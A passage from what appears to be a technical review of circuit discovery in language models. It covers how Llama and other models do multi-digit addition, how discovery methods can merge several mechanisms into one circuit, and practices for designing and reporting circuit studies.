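They also tested two explanations of the model's mistakes on 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. If the model failed because too few heuristics applied to a prompt, the incorrect answers should have had fewer relevant neurons, but they had more. The neurons did give the right answer less total support on the prompts the model got wrong, but the difference was small, so the heuristics explain the model's successes better than its errors.

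All four models in the study can put several digits in one token. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a similar analysis might lead to different conclusions for models that write numbers one digit at a time, since the methods people use for arithmetic depend on separating a number into digits.

### Separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds

A year later, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found more structure in Llama 3 8B. They looked for neurons that distinguish between the sums at one digit position. For example, a neuron involved in the units should respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, because both require 7 + 1. They then replaced the activations of all the neurons they had found for one position with those from another problem. If they ran 347 + 231 = 578 with the units neurons' activations from 261 + 512 = 773, the model should answer 573.

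On 200 pairs of addition problems, Llama 3 8B gave exactly the predicted answer 51% of the time for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were between 15% and 33.5%. Baeumel and colleagues tried seven thresholds for including neurons and reported the best one for each circuit, so these rates are probably slightly too high. The addition circuits in Llama 3 8B were also large, together including about 60% of the neurons in an average layer among those examined. Still, changing one digit and leaving the other two alone is a specific result, and it would be surprising if the model had no separate processing for digits.

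The main experiments excluded every problem with a carry, such as 347 + 285. This removes about two thirds of all additions of three-digit numbers with three-digit answers. Without carries, each digit of the answer depends only on the two digits in its column, so three independent circuits can solve every problem. The dataset therefore suits the expected algorithm, much as the IOI templates suit the removal of repeated names.

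Baeumel and colleagues tested carries in a separate experiment. They again started with 347 + 231 = 578, but took the units neurons' activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If those neurons also passed on the carry, the answer should become 582. Instead, the answer whose probability rose most was 572, which has the new units digit but no carry. They infer that another mechanism probably handles carries. Their circuits may well be part of how Llama 3 adds, but most three-digit additions also need that other mechanism, which they did not identify.

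Tokenization can't explain why this account differs from the bag of heuristics, because both studies used Llama 3 8B with one-token operands and answers. Other differences between the studies might explain it. Nikankin and colleagues allowed carries and selected about 1.5% of neurons by patching, while Baeumel and colleagues excluded carries and selected a much larger group by how well the neurons separated digit sums. The first study also plotted neurons against whole numbers, which tends to reveal ranges, while the second plotted them against digits, which tends to reveal digit patterns.

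The two accounts may also describe the same neurons. In a small exploratory analysis, Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron in the hundreds circuit that responded to results from 900 to 999. Among three-digit answers, these are the same numbers as those with 9 as their hundreds digit. A result such as 1,950, which fits only the second description, would distinguish the two, but Llama 3 can't write it as one token. It is easier to test whether a neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 is detecting a tens digit, because it should then also respond to results from 250 to 280.

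### From symbols to words and code

Naganna and colleagues then tested whether the heuristic neurons depend on how a problem is written. They presented the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. For each format and operation, they aimed to collect 200 problems that the model answered correctly, and used half of them to rank the neurons. They looked for neurons that ranked highly in all three formats.

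The filter removed more calculations in some formats than in others. On multiplication, Llama 3 8B was right 75.4% of the time with symbols, 96.9% with code and 65.3% with word problems. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the three models, was right only 21.0% of the time with symbols but 73.3% with code. Because a model could get the same calculation right in one format and wrong in another, Naganna and colleagues could ask whether the failed format used different neurons.

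Naganna and colleagues took problems that Llama 3 8B had solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures for addition and subtraction, and 80–85% for multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share one circuit and that failures occur when it is in the wrong state.

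The experiment is better evidence for a shared final stage than for a shared calculation. The copied activations came from the last position in the prompt, in the second half of the network, where the model works out its answer and prepares to write it. The successful run had the same operands as the failed run, and therefore the same correct answer. If the copied neurons already carried that answer, they could correct the failed run even if the model computed it differently in the two formats.

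The neurons' roles were similar across formats but often not identical. Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same heuristic labels in all three formats (53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication). The average overlap between the labels in two formats was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most neurons kept some of their labels.

Naganna and colleagues varied the question, but the answer was always a single-token number between 0 and 999. Their results are good evidence that the heuristic neurons are not specific to symbols, but they do not show whether the same neurons would produce an answer of two or three tokens.

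### Writing an answer over several passes

Studies of longer answers suggest that single-token findings only partly carry over. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) compared Llama 3 8B with Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, which both write one digit per token. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's activations, to identify the digits of a three-digit sum just before the model wrote the first token. In Llama 3, the probes identified all three digits with high accuracy. In Gemma and Mistral, they identified the first digit well and the second less well, but their accuracy on the units digit was below 24% in every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing.

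Some of this contrast is built into the task, since Llama 3 has to write all three digits at once. Baeumel and colleagues propose that Gemma and Mistral make up for the missing units by looking just one digit ahead. For a sum of two numbers, this would determine the carry unless the next pair of digits added up to 9, in which case the model would have to guess.

They calculate that this shortcut would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to Gemma's 97.1% and Mistral's 94.6%. However, their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common. Ten of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, so guessing on those would give an overall accuracy of about 95%. Gemma did better than that, and so did both models when the prompt included a worked example. The models may therefore get some information from the units after all.

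The pattern of errors is better evidence than the overall accuracy. On five sets of 100 problems, Gemma and Mistral had trouble with the first digit in the two sets where the tens digits added to 9. They did well in the other three, including one where the tens digits produced a carry.

Baeumel and colleagues also gave Llama 3 six-digit numbers, which made it write each answer as two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, it writes "223" and then "016". To get the 3 in "223" right, it needs a carry that starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds, where 3 + 6 = 9. Accuracy on that digit fell sharply in such problems, but not when the carry started in the hundreds. This is the most direct comparison available, because the model is the same and only the length of the numbers changed. Llama 3 can produce three digits at once within a token, but it has the same difficulty as the other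 models when this kind of carry crosses from one token to another. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the neurons that produce one-token sums also produce two-token sums.

*Modular Arithmetic* adds evidence from the internals of Gemma 2 9B, another model that writes numbers one digit at a time. Before its first output digit, the hundreds circuit took up 70–90% of the neurons in an average late layer. A tens circuit appeared in a few layers and then shrank, and there was no units circuit. The method and problems were the same as for Llama 3, so the missing units circuit is probably due to tokenization, although the two models also differ in their training. Someone who studied only Llama 3 might have expected all three circuits in Gemma.

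The one-digit shortcut has a rival of its own. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and examined its activations at every output digit. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential. For the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum, this is

carry potential = (sum of the tens digits) / 10 + (sum of the units digits) / 100

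The carry is the whole-number part of the carry potential. For 347 + 285, the carry potential is 12/10 + 12/100 = 1.32, so the carry is 1. For 347 + 255, it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is barely 1. If the model's estimate is slightly noisy, it will make most of its mistakes when the true value is close to a whole number.

Both accounts predict errors on 347 + 255, but they differ on 340 + 250, where the tens also add to 9 and the carry potential is 0.90. A model that looks only one digit ahead would have to guess on both, while a model with a noisy estimate should find 340 + 250 easier. Wen and colleagues found that the activations in Qwen's last layer changed smoothly with the carry potential, and that errors clustered between neighbouring digits. This shows that the information is present, but is weaker evidence that the model uses it to choose the digit. They also studied a different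 model from those in *The Lookahead Limitation*, so both accounts could be right.

The format of the output may affect whether a model learns to carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model trained on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. The model learned to represent the incoming carry at each space, just before it wrote the digit that depended on it, but a one-token answer has no such intermediate positions.

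### Longer numbers and different circuits

*Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (Sun, Sun and Shepard, 2024) tested Gemma 2 2B on additions with one to eight digits in each operand, which makes 64 combinations of lengths. For answers of several tokens, it averaged the probability of the correct token over all positions in the answer. It found different patterns of important attention heads for operands of equal length, for problems with a single-digit operand, and for the rest. The paper interprets these differences as changes of algorithm. A follow-up, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025), compared the importance of every connection across the same 64 combinations and found about five groups of similar circuits.

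If those groups are real, a dataset with a narrow range of numbers could miss most of them. Operands of up to three digits cover only nine of the 64 combinations, and operands of up to two digits cover four. But the number of groups depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. Sun's five groups come from a correlation threshold of 0.6, and a threshold of 0.4 gives only one.

It is also unclear whether the model changes its algorithm for longer numbers or only which positions it attends to. Gemma's tokenizer gives each digit its own token, so longer numbers move the matching digits further apart and add output steps. Different attention heads might carry out the same procedure over different distances. Sun and colleagues patched only attention heads, assuming that these carry out the algorithm, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found that feed-forward blocks mattered more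 for arithmetic. The study by Sun and colleagues is a good reason not to assume that a circuit for short numbers will explain long ones, but it doesn't establish that the model adds them by a different method.

### Names of more than one token

Names could raise similar problems. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Marisol" into "Mar" and "isol", and "Marlon" into "Mar" and "lon". In an IOI sentence about these two people, both possible answers begin with the same token, so the logit difference in the first pass is zero even if the model has already computed who should receive the drink. The logits can distinguish the two names only in the second pass. "Mar" also occurs twice after the sentence has mentioned each person once, so a head that matches single tokens would detect a repeated name where there isn't one.

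There is much less evidence about names than about numbers, and few studies have tested a circuit found with one-token names on longer ones. The closest evidence comes from factual recall, where prompts can include long names. Meng and colleagues found the peak at the last token of the subject, by which point the model has read the whole name. In a one-token name, the first and last tokens are the same, so an IOI dataset can't show whether the model does anything special once a name is complete. However, the model completes the factual prompts with something about the person, so they don't show how it chooses between two long names or writes one out.

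## Treating the whole dataset as one mechanism

Adding long names and numbers to a dataset would make it more varied, but most discovery methods would still return a single circuit for it. They score each connection on every prompt, average the scores, and add connections in rank order until the circuit is faithful enough. They never check whether the model handles all the prompts the same way.

Suppose a model uses one connection on half the prompts and a different one on the other half, and each scores 0.8 where the model uses it and 0 elsewhere. Both average 0.4, so both will probably be included in the circuit, although the model never uses them together. A connection that scores 0.8 on only 5% of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.04 and may be left out. If a connection helps the right answer on half the prompts and hurts it equally on the other half, its average is zero.

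### One circuit for two tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao tested the one-mechanism assumption in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing tasks. One task was addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". Another, called entity binding, requires the model to track which object is in which container. For example, given that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, it has to complete "Box D contains the" with "key".

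They searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on 600 prompts at a time, each time keeping the top 5% of connections. The circuits had the following faithfulness on new prompts:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Half arithmetic, half entity binding | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

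Each task's circuit failed on the other task, but the mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Someone who mistook the mixture for a single task could not have detected the error from the faithfulness scores.

Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic one, 55% only in the entity-binding one, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit therefore looks like a combination of two mechanisms rather than a third one that handles both tasks. All the circuits were the same size, so the mixed circuit contained only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's connections, yet it matched that circuit's score on arithmetic. Many connections in a circuit of this size must therefore be replaceable.

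The mixture did not have to be even. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit for completing repeated sequences scored −0.47 on IOI. When IOI sentences made up 30% of the discovery prompts, the resulting circuit scored 88% as high as one found on IOI alone.

Rai, Geva and Yao used a refined version of edge attribution patching for these results, and the pattern held in all ten combinations of model and task pair. With the simpler original method, it held in seven of nine. One of the exceptions was again arithmetic and entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding. So discovery methods sometimes merge two mechanisms in a way that isn't visible in the faithfulness score.

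### Variants of the same task

Prompts with the same task label might need different mechanisms, which is a more realistic worry than mixing addition with boxes by accident. Rai, Geva and Yao wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence form, the number of items or the kind of words. They then compared pairs of variants by testing each variant's circuit on the other's prompts.

They counted a transfer as a failure if the borrowed circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than a noise margin. They estimated the margin by resampling the test prompts. The 136 pairs came from three models:

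| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplied 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. The 86 one-way transfers are also hard to interpret, because one mechanism might include the other or the two might only share some parts. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where the eighth-box circuit scored 0.93. The eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, where the first-box circuit scored 0.80. This counts as a successful transfer because the rule penalises only shortfalls, but a score well above 1, as in S2 Hacking, can be a sign that the circuit no longer behaves like the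 model.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms. Three of them compare ordinary names with labels such as "Person X" and "Person Y" in the IOI task, each in a different model. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell short by 27 percentage points in one direction and 13 in the other. But the labels also add a cue that ordinary names don't provide. "Person" comes before every letter and also ends the prompt, so the model could use the earlier pairings of "Person" with a letter.

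The noise margin accounts for variation from the choice of test prompts, but not from repeating the search. This omission matters for the closest result, a shortfall of 5.9 points against a margin of 5.3. Variation between searches is unlikely to explain the largest shortfall in this group, 53.8 points, which occurred when the researchers used Qwen's third-box circuit on questions about the eighth box.

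### Grouping prompts before the search

The remedy that Rai, Geva and Yao propose is to divide the dataset into groups first and then run an ordinary discovery method on each group. Their version, DCD-Cluster, has four steps:

1. Score every connection separately on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress each prompt's marks to 20 numbers and use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group prompts with similar numbers.
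4. Find one circuit for each group.

The algorithm's input does not include the task or variant each prompt came from. As a control, the researchers randomly divided the same prompts into groups of the same sizes.

In all three models, every group that DCD-Cluster formed contained prompts from only one task, and each group's circuit generally did well on its own task and badly on the others. Circuits from the random groups worked on all the tasks, as expected, since those groups mixed prompts from different tasks.

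Results within tasks were weaker. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, DCD-Cluster put most prompts of the two variants in different groups. The circuits showed a clear division of labour in four of these pairs and a weaker one in another, while random groups produced a division of labour in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, DCD-Cluster was not consistently better than random grouping. So it can find large differences between prompts, but researchers can't yet rely on it to find subtle ones.

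### Prompt families in the IOI task

Another way to avoid averaging is to trace a separate circuit for every prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this with ACC++, a method that needs no corrupted prompts. ACC++ starts from the attention heads that directly affect the answer and works backwards, explaining why each head attends where it does.

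A head's comparison of two positions can be written as a sum over pairs of directions:

attention score = Σ_k σ_k × (x · u_k) × (y · v_k)

Here x is the activation at the attending position, y is the activation at the position it attends to, u_k and v_k are a pair of directions, and σ_k is the strength of that pair. Both x and y are sums of earlier components' outputs, so each part of the score can be traced to one component and one direction. ACC++ removes these contributions one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals. The model can therefore use the same heads but different signals on two prompts.

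Franco and colleagues used IOI prompts with 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced a circuit for each prompt the model answered correctly. They then grouped the circuits by how many signals each pair shared. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups, one for sentences that name the recipient first and one for sentences that name the giver first. In Pythia-160M, a similar-sized model, they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording. The relevant grouping therefore depends on the model, and dividing the dataset by name order alone would have missed most of the variation in Pythia.

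The signals suggest a reason for GPT-2's two groups. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at "to", and a Name Mover Head then attends to "Kelly". When the recipient comes first, this cue would point to the wrong person. In that case, the same Name Mover Head receives more general signals about repetition and parallel structure. This is further evidence that removing repeated names describes, at best, only part of what GPT-2 does.

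A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of GPT-2's signals had descriptions that passed a test for fitting better than chance. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. They did not test whether a circuit from one group would work on the other group's prompts.

Rai, Geva and Yao have run that test, with circuits found by a different method. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit from giver-first prompts scored 0.55 on recipient-first prompts, close to the recipient-first circuit's 0.59. The recipient-first circuit scored only 0.52 on giver-first prompts, where the giver-first circuit scored 0.85. A slower method, which ablates each connection directly, gave the same pattern. The name order therefore affects the computation. But the one-way transfer counts against two wholly separate mechanisms, and would fit a shared mechanism with some extra parts for giver-first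 sentences.

### 75 circuits for one copying task

Different circuits can also apparently carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a simple copying task. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, and the model should produce the target. The rule doesn't depend on which words are used, so the researchers could vary how common the words were in the training text without changing the task.

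They used four frequency bands, with words of similar length in each, and a control set that sampled words according to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three separately generated datasets for each model and each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits seemed to specialise when judged by their connections. In four of the five models, circuits for rarer words were consistently larger, and in all five, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. But the difference in overlap was small. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different bands.

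Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added the ones specific to a single band. If those extra connections did something special for rare words, say, they should have improved accuracy on rare words more than on common ones. The researchers measured

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band's own prompts

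In Pythia-1.4B, the band-specific connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own prompts and by 73.3 points on the others, for an efficiency of 97%. The other models had efficiencies between 81% and 96%. The same number of random connections raised accuracy by only one to three points. The band-specific connections therefore helped with almost any words. About 90% of them appeared in only one of the three runs for their band, which suggests that most were one of several interchangeable routes that ACDC could have kept.

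A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on a band's own prompts remained, and it was statistically significant in every model. Makou and colleagues attribute it to the type of ablation, because it was no longer significant when they replaced activations with averages or zeros. But with averages, the estimated advantage in the three biggest models rose to about five to seven points, so the lack of significance is poor evidence that the advantage had disappeared. With zeros, those models could barely do the task. A slight specialisation by frequency therefore remains possible.

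In another test, they copied the model's activations at the last position of one prompt into a prompt from a different band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. Copying worked best in the last layer or a few layers before it, so the copied activations may already have contained the answer, as in the experiment on arithmetic formats.

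### A control with two known mechanisms

To check that the tests could detect different mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained ten small models on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the seven models that learned both rules, disabling most of the attention heads damaged only the copying, and disabling the corresponding feed-forward blocks damaged only the memorised answers.

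The researchers ran the same discovery and transfer tests on those six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.056, so connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms when one depends on attention and the other on feed-forward blocks. The control does not show that they would detect mechanisms that are much harder to separate, which large models may contain.

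Makou and colleagues also repeated the main transfer test on subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are". Transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99%, although in Pythia-410M circuits again performed slightly but significantly better on their own band's prompts. They acknowledge that the study covers one model family, two tasks and one kind of variation. Their circuits also specify only which components are connected, not where in the sentence each connection is used. If two bands used the same connection at different positions, a transferred circuit would keep it at both, and the mechanisms would look more alike than they are.

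The study does not contradict the results of Rai, Geva and Yao. Changing how common a word is does not affect the copying rule or the layout of the prompt, while asking about a different box or replacing names with labels changes what the model has to find. A model could quite plausibly use one mechanism in the first case and several in the second.

### Overlap and transfer as evidence

Overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and adding three had an overlap of only 0.36, but each worked on the other's prompts as well as the other circuit did. Two IOI circuits in the same model, one for sentences with three people and one for sentences that mention the recipient twice, had a higher overlap of 0.47 but fell short on each other's prompts by 24 and 6 points.

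Among the 136 pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 for those that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way. Circuits found on two halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of just 0.58. Overlap therefore gives some indication of which pairs transfer neither way, but it doesn't distinguish one-way from two-way transfer.

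The figure can also depend on trivial choices. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in two models trained to write steps of formal proofs. Many heads had equal scores. With the same circuits and scores, the overlap was 0.666 when the researchers broke ties by the order in which the heads were listed, and 0.028 when they broke them at random.

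Transfer is more informative because it measures whether the differences between two circuits affect the answers. But the test has to keep only the connections in the circuit. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, which lets in information the circuit was supposed to exclude and would make almost any circuit appear to transfer. In Pythia-1.4B, keeping these extra connections raised the accuracy of the connections shared by all five conditions by 85 percentage points.

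Even under a strict test, two-way transfer doesn't prove there is only one mechanism. If two datasets contain the same mixture of mechanisms, their circuits may each include all of them and transfer perfectly. A failed transfer isn't conclusive either, since a circuit may be too small to include everything a harder variant needs. Circuit size is a less likely explanation when transfer fails in both directions, especially if each circuit does well on its own prompts and much worse on the other's.

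### What grouping by attribution assumes

DCD-Cluster assumes that prompts with similar connection scores share a mechanism, rather than that all prompts do. But the addition prompts in Llama show that prompts with different scores can share a mechanism too. The method separated two-number and three-number sums perfectly, although their circuits were interchangeable. It had evidently detected a difference in the prompts that had no measurable effect on how well the circuits worked.

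The scores also depend on the corrupted prompts. In the IOI experiments, Rai, Geva and Yao corrupted most sentences by replacing the second mention of the giver with another name, so components that track only grammar score zero. If two sets of sentences differed only in how the model used such components, DCD-Cluster would put them in the same group. An expectation about the algorithm can therefore influence the groups through the choice of corruption, even though nobody labels the prompts. ACC++ avoids this problem because it uses no corrupted prompts, but grouping its circuits still requires deciding how different two sets of signals must be to belong in separate groups.

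Researchers also have to choose the number of groups for k-means, which returns that many whether or not the data contain them. An automatic rule chose a median of ten groups for datasets with two or three variants, so Rai, Geva and Yao set the number of groups to match the known variants in the within-task experiments. Those results show what the method can recover when researchers already know how many kinds of prompt there are. They would not know this for a new dataset, and the number of kinds of prompt they wrote might not match the number of mechanisms in the model.

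Grouping prompts also risks double dipping. If researchers group prompts by their connection scores and then build circuits from the same scores, the circuits will tend to differ even if the groups reflect only noise. Rai, Geva and Yao guard against this by testing the circuits on held-out prompts and comparing them with circuits from random groups. They treat each group as a hypothesis about a mechanism, which seems right. But their own transfer results give no reason to think the hypothesis is true for Llama's two groups of sums.

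## Design practices that reduce the risk

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* used held-out prompts and random groups to keep its clustering results from being circular. Researchers can build similar safeguards into every stage of a circuit study, starting before they write the first prompt. Most of these safeguards take little effort, but some are better supported by evidence than others, and a safeguard against one bias usually doesn't reduce the others.

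### Writing down rival algorithms

Researchers can avoid prompts that merely suit the expected algorithm by writing down at least one rival and including prompts for which the two give different answers, as the DoubleIO sentences do for IOI. A handful of these can provide more evidence about which algorithm a model uses than thousands of prompts for which both give the same answer. Suppose that, when the answers differ, a model gives the one its own algorithm requires 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Each answer that fits the expected algorithm instead of the rival multiplies the odds of the expected algorithm by 0.9/0.1, or 9, so three of them multiply the odds by 729. A prompt for which both algorithms give the same answer leaves the odds unchanged. This calculation treats the model's answers as independent, which is doubtful for prompts from a single template because a quirk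 of wording could affect them all, so it is better to spread the separating prompts over several templates.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) showed what can go wrong without such prompts. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using language model activations on short biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could succeed by recognising either profession or gender. On a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the predictions of the classifier built on Pythia-70M matched profession 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4%. The classifier had mostly learned gender, which testing it on biographies like those in the training set could not have revealed.

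Marks and colleagues then tried to remove the gender rule without using the balanced set. They inspected the 67 internal features they found the classifier relied on and ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy rose to 88.5% for profession and fell to 54.0% for gender, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Looking inside a model can therefore partly make up for missing prompts. But they knew what to look for because they had deliberately built the overlap between gender and profession into the data, and they still needed the balanced set to show that the repair had worked.

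The main difficulty with this practice is working out the candidate rules and the prompts that separate them. Four rules make six pairs to separate, although one prompt can separate several pairs, and nobody can list every rival rule. Separating prompts also tend to be longer or odder than ordinary ones, so researchers need control prompts that are equally odd but don't separate the rules. Wang and colleagues used such a control when they compared DoubleIO sentences with sentences that had an extra mention of the subject.

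### Choosing tasks without an algorithm in mind

If researchers pick only tasks with a neat known procedure, they will learn mainly about behaviour that such procedures can describe. Mueller and colleagues included IOI and arithmetic in the MIB benchmark because researchers had studied them heavily. They chose two other tasks because these had received little study. One consists of multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt. The other is ARC, a set of school science questions. A few researchers, including Lieberum and colleagues, had already studied multiple choice, but nobody had run causal experiments on ARC.

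Mueller and colleagues feared that repeated work on the same tasks would produce methods that do well only on narrow data. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B give some support to this worry. They measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and took the area between the resulting curve and a horizontal line at 1, so that 0 is the best score. The table compares random circuits with two versions of EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching:

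| Task | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Object colours | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Science, easier questions | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Science, harder questions | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

Both methods were almost perfect on the familiar tasks and clearly worse on the others. Low accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because Llama answered 93% of the easier science questions correctly but only 69% of the IOI prompts. Gemma-2 2B did not show the same pattern, as EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.04 on both IOI and the easier science questions, and 0.02 on object colours. The science questions also vary much more than IOI sentences do, so the methods may have done worse on them in Llama for that reason, rather than because the questions were new to researchers.

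Researchers who choose an unfamiliar task can still form expectations about it. In another part of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues proposed an algorithm for each task and tried to locate the algorithm's variables inside the models. For both multiple-choice tasks, they proposed that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then retrieves its letter.

But these tests could fail, and on addition they largely did. The proposed algorithm was the school method, with a variable for carrying the one. If researchers run 17 + 25 but replace its carry with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, a model using this algorithm should answer 32 instead of 42. Averaged over layers, the best methods produced the predicted answer 33% of the time in Gemma, no better than chance, and 52% of the time in Llama. Mueller and colleagues report this as poor performance, which makes their stronger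 results on multiple choice more credible.

Marks and colleagues went further and let an algorithm choose the behaviours. Their procedure for Pythia-70M has three steps:

1. Take a large collection of text. For each passage and the token that follows it, compute a list of numbers that describes how the model predicts that token. One version uses the direction in which training on that token would change the model.
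2. Group the passages with similar lists.
3. Find a circuit for each group.

This produced thousands of circuits. One group of passages involved continuing a sequence, such as writing "4" after "Step 1", "Step 2" and "Step 3". Another involved predicting "to" in phrases such as "asked to" and "direct the user to". Nobody had written these passages to suit an algorithm. The model used several mechanisms in each group. In the second, one feature promoted "to" after words like "asked", while another promoted it after the object of a verb, such as "the user".

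The method requires sparse autoencoders, which take a lot of compute to train. The quality of the groups is also hard to judge. Marks and colleagues call this an open problem, and much of their own evaluation is qualitative. Researchers still choose which groups to describe and what to call them. The procedure prevents them from writing prompts to suit their explanation, but they can still read the explanation into the passages afterwards.

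### Reporting what filters remove

Researchers should publish the number of prompts before and after each filter in a small table. For a correctness filter, these counts give the model's error rate, which limits how far the filter can change the mix of mechanisms. Readers can then tell whether the filter is a concern.

When each experiment needs several correct answers, a model's accuracy on single prompts can greatly understate how many examples are filtered out. In their search for variables, Mueller and colleagues dropped an example if the model was wrong on the original prompt or any of its counterfactuals. Gemma-2 2B got 79% of the easier science questions right. If it did equally well on the counterfactuals and its errors were independent, 62% of the examples with one counterfactual would remain (0.79²), and 49% of those with two (0.79³).

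Rerunning discovery without the filter is also worthwhile. The studies of error agreement did not compare filtered with unfiltered discovery data, so the case for doing this rests more on reasoning about selection than on experiments. But the rerun often takes little compute. Edge attribution patching scores every connection in a model with two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas exact patching needs a separate test for each connection. The unfiltered run should use a metric that rewards a circuit for matching the model, since one that rewards correct answers would favour circuits that fix the model's mistakes.

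If searches on filtered and unfiltered prompts find different circuits, the filter may not be the reason. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) ran EAP-IG on four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same set of about 10,000 and got noticeably different circuits. Their own method, CEAP, was at least as stable, and often more so. Researchers therefore need to repeat both searches on several samples and check whether the filter changes the circuit more than resampling does.

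Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. In their copying task, the connections shared by most word-frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model larger than 70 million parameters. This filter removes noise well, but it could also remove a real mechanism that the model uses on only a few prompts.

### Testing an agreement circuit on new templates

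Researchers should test a circuit on sentence forms that they did not use to find it. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) did this for subject-verb agreement in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B, using 400 pairs such as "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are".

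They then measured the agreement gap, which is the log probability of the verb that fits the first sentence minus that of the verb that fits the second. Let G be the gap on the first sentence, G′ the gap on the second, G_avg the gap on the first after they replaced the circuit's activations with averages, and G_swap the gap on the first after they replaced those activations with the ones from the second. Then

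necessity = (G − G_avg) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G′)

On new sentences of the original form, G was 3.48 and G′ was −3.48. Averaging reduced the gap to 0.76, which gives a necessity of 2.72/3.48, or 78%. Swapping changed it to −2.29, which gives a sufficiency of 5.77/6.96, or 83%. They ran the same tests on three other sentence forms and on 80 examples from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

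| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original form, with a prepositional phrase | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
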